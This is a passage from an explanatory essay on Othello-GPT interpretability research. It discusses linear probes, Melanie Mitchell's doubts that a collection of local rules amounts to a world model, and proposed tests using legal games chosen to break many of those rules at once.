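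The probe for parity revealed more about robustness than the probe for the task's answer. To forecast how a model will behave on longer inputs, a researcher could therefore probe for the intermediate results that each candidate method would produce and check which layers they appear in. This requires knowing the candidate methods in advance, which is much harder for Othello than for rearranging three objects.

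### Is a collection of rules a world model?

In her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers what the students' findings mean. She was unconvinced by the original nonlinear probes but impressed by the linear ones, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear result. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is relevant to its task and affects its moves.

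She also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and doubts that a large collection of local rules is either. She compares such a collection to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that predicted where the planets would appear. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, makes it much easier to answer new questions than epicycles do. She thinks people may form abstract models partly because they can't memorise thousands of special cases, whereas a large network can.

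One reply is that every network has to compute a board from local operations. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of checks on individual squares. If a computer did all the checks at once, someone who saw only the checks could easily miss the short loop that generates them. Similarly, one sentence in the rules of Othello generates all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal.

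Othello-GPT has no weights that it reuses from one square to the next, so it would need a separate copy of even a perfect rule for every location. The rule about column d could therefore be part of a general method, even though it applies only to that part of the board. Checking whether other columns have matching neurons would be more informative. If they all do, that would suggest a common method, while if only some do, that would favour Mitchell's view.

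The other reply is that the model trained on random games is almost never wrong, even after forced detours. That accuracy rules out a crude set of rules but cannot show that the rules are general, because the random detours resembled the model's training games. The networks that had apparently memorised which counts were odd were also almost perfect on familiar inputs.

Mitchell suggests that a collection of rules for the ordinary Othello board could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. This test would be hard to interpret because Othello-GPT has only 60 tokens for moves, so it would need new tokens and further training before it could play on the larger board. Even a network with an exact method for the ordinary board might need many games to build copies of that method for the new squares.

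A better test would use legal games on the ordinary board, chosen so that many of the local rules are wrong at once. One rule is wrong in the position with White's move at d1, and researchers could search for games in which dozens are wrong. They would compare the model's errors in these games with its errors in other games of the same length, both in the decoded board and in the legality of its moves. They would first need a much longer list of rules, since a handful of neurons explains only a small part of how the model computes its board.

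If the model made errors much more often in games where more of its rules went wrong, its accuracy would depend on such games being rare in its training data, as Mitchell's view implies. If it stayed almost perfect even in games designed to mislead it, its local rules would together amount to a general method for tracking the board.
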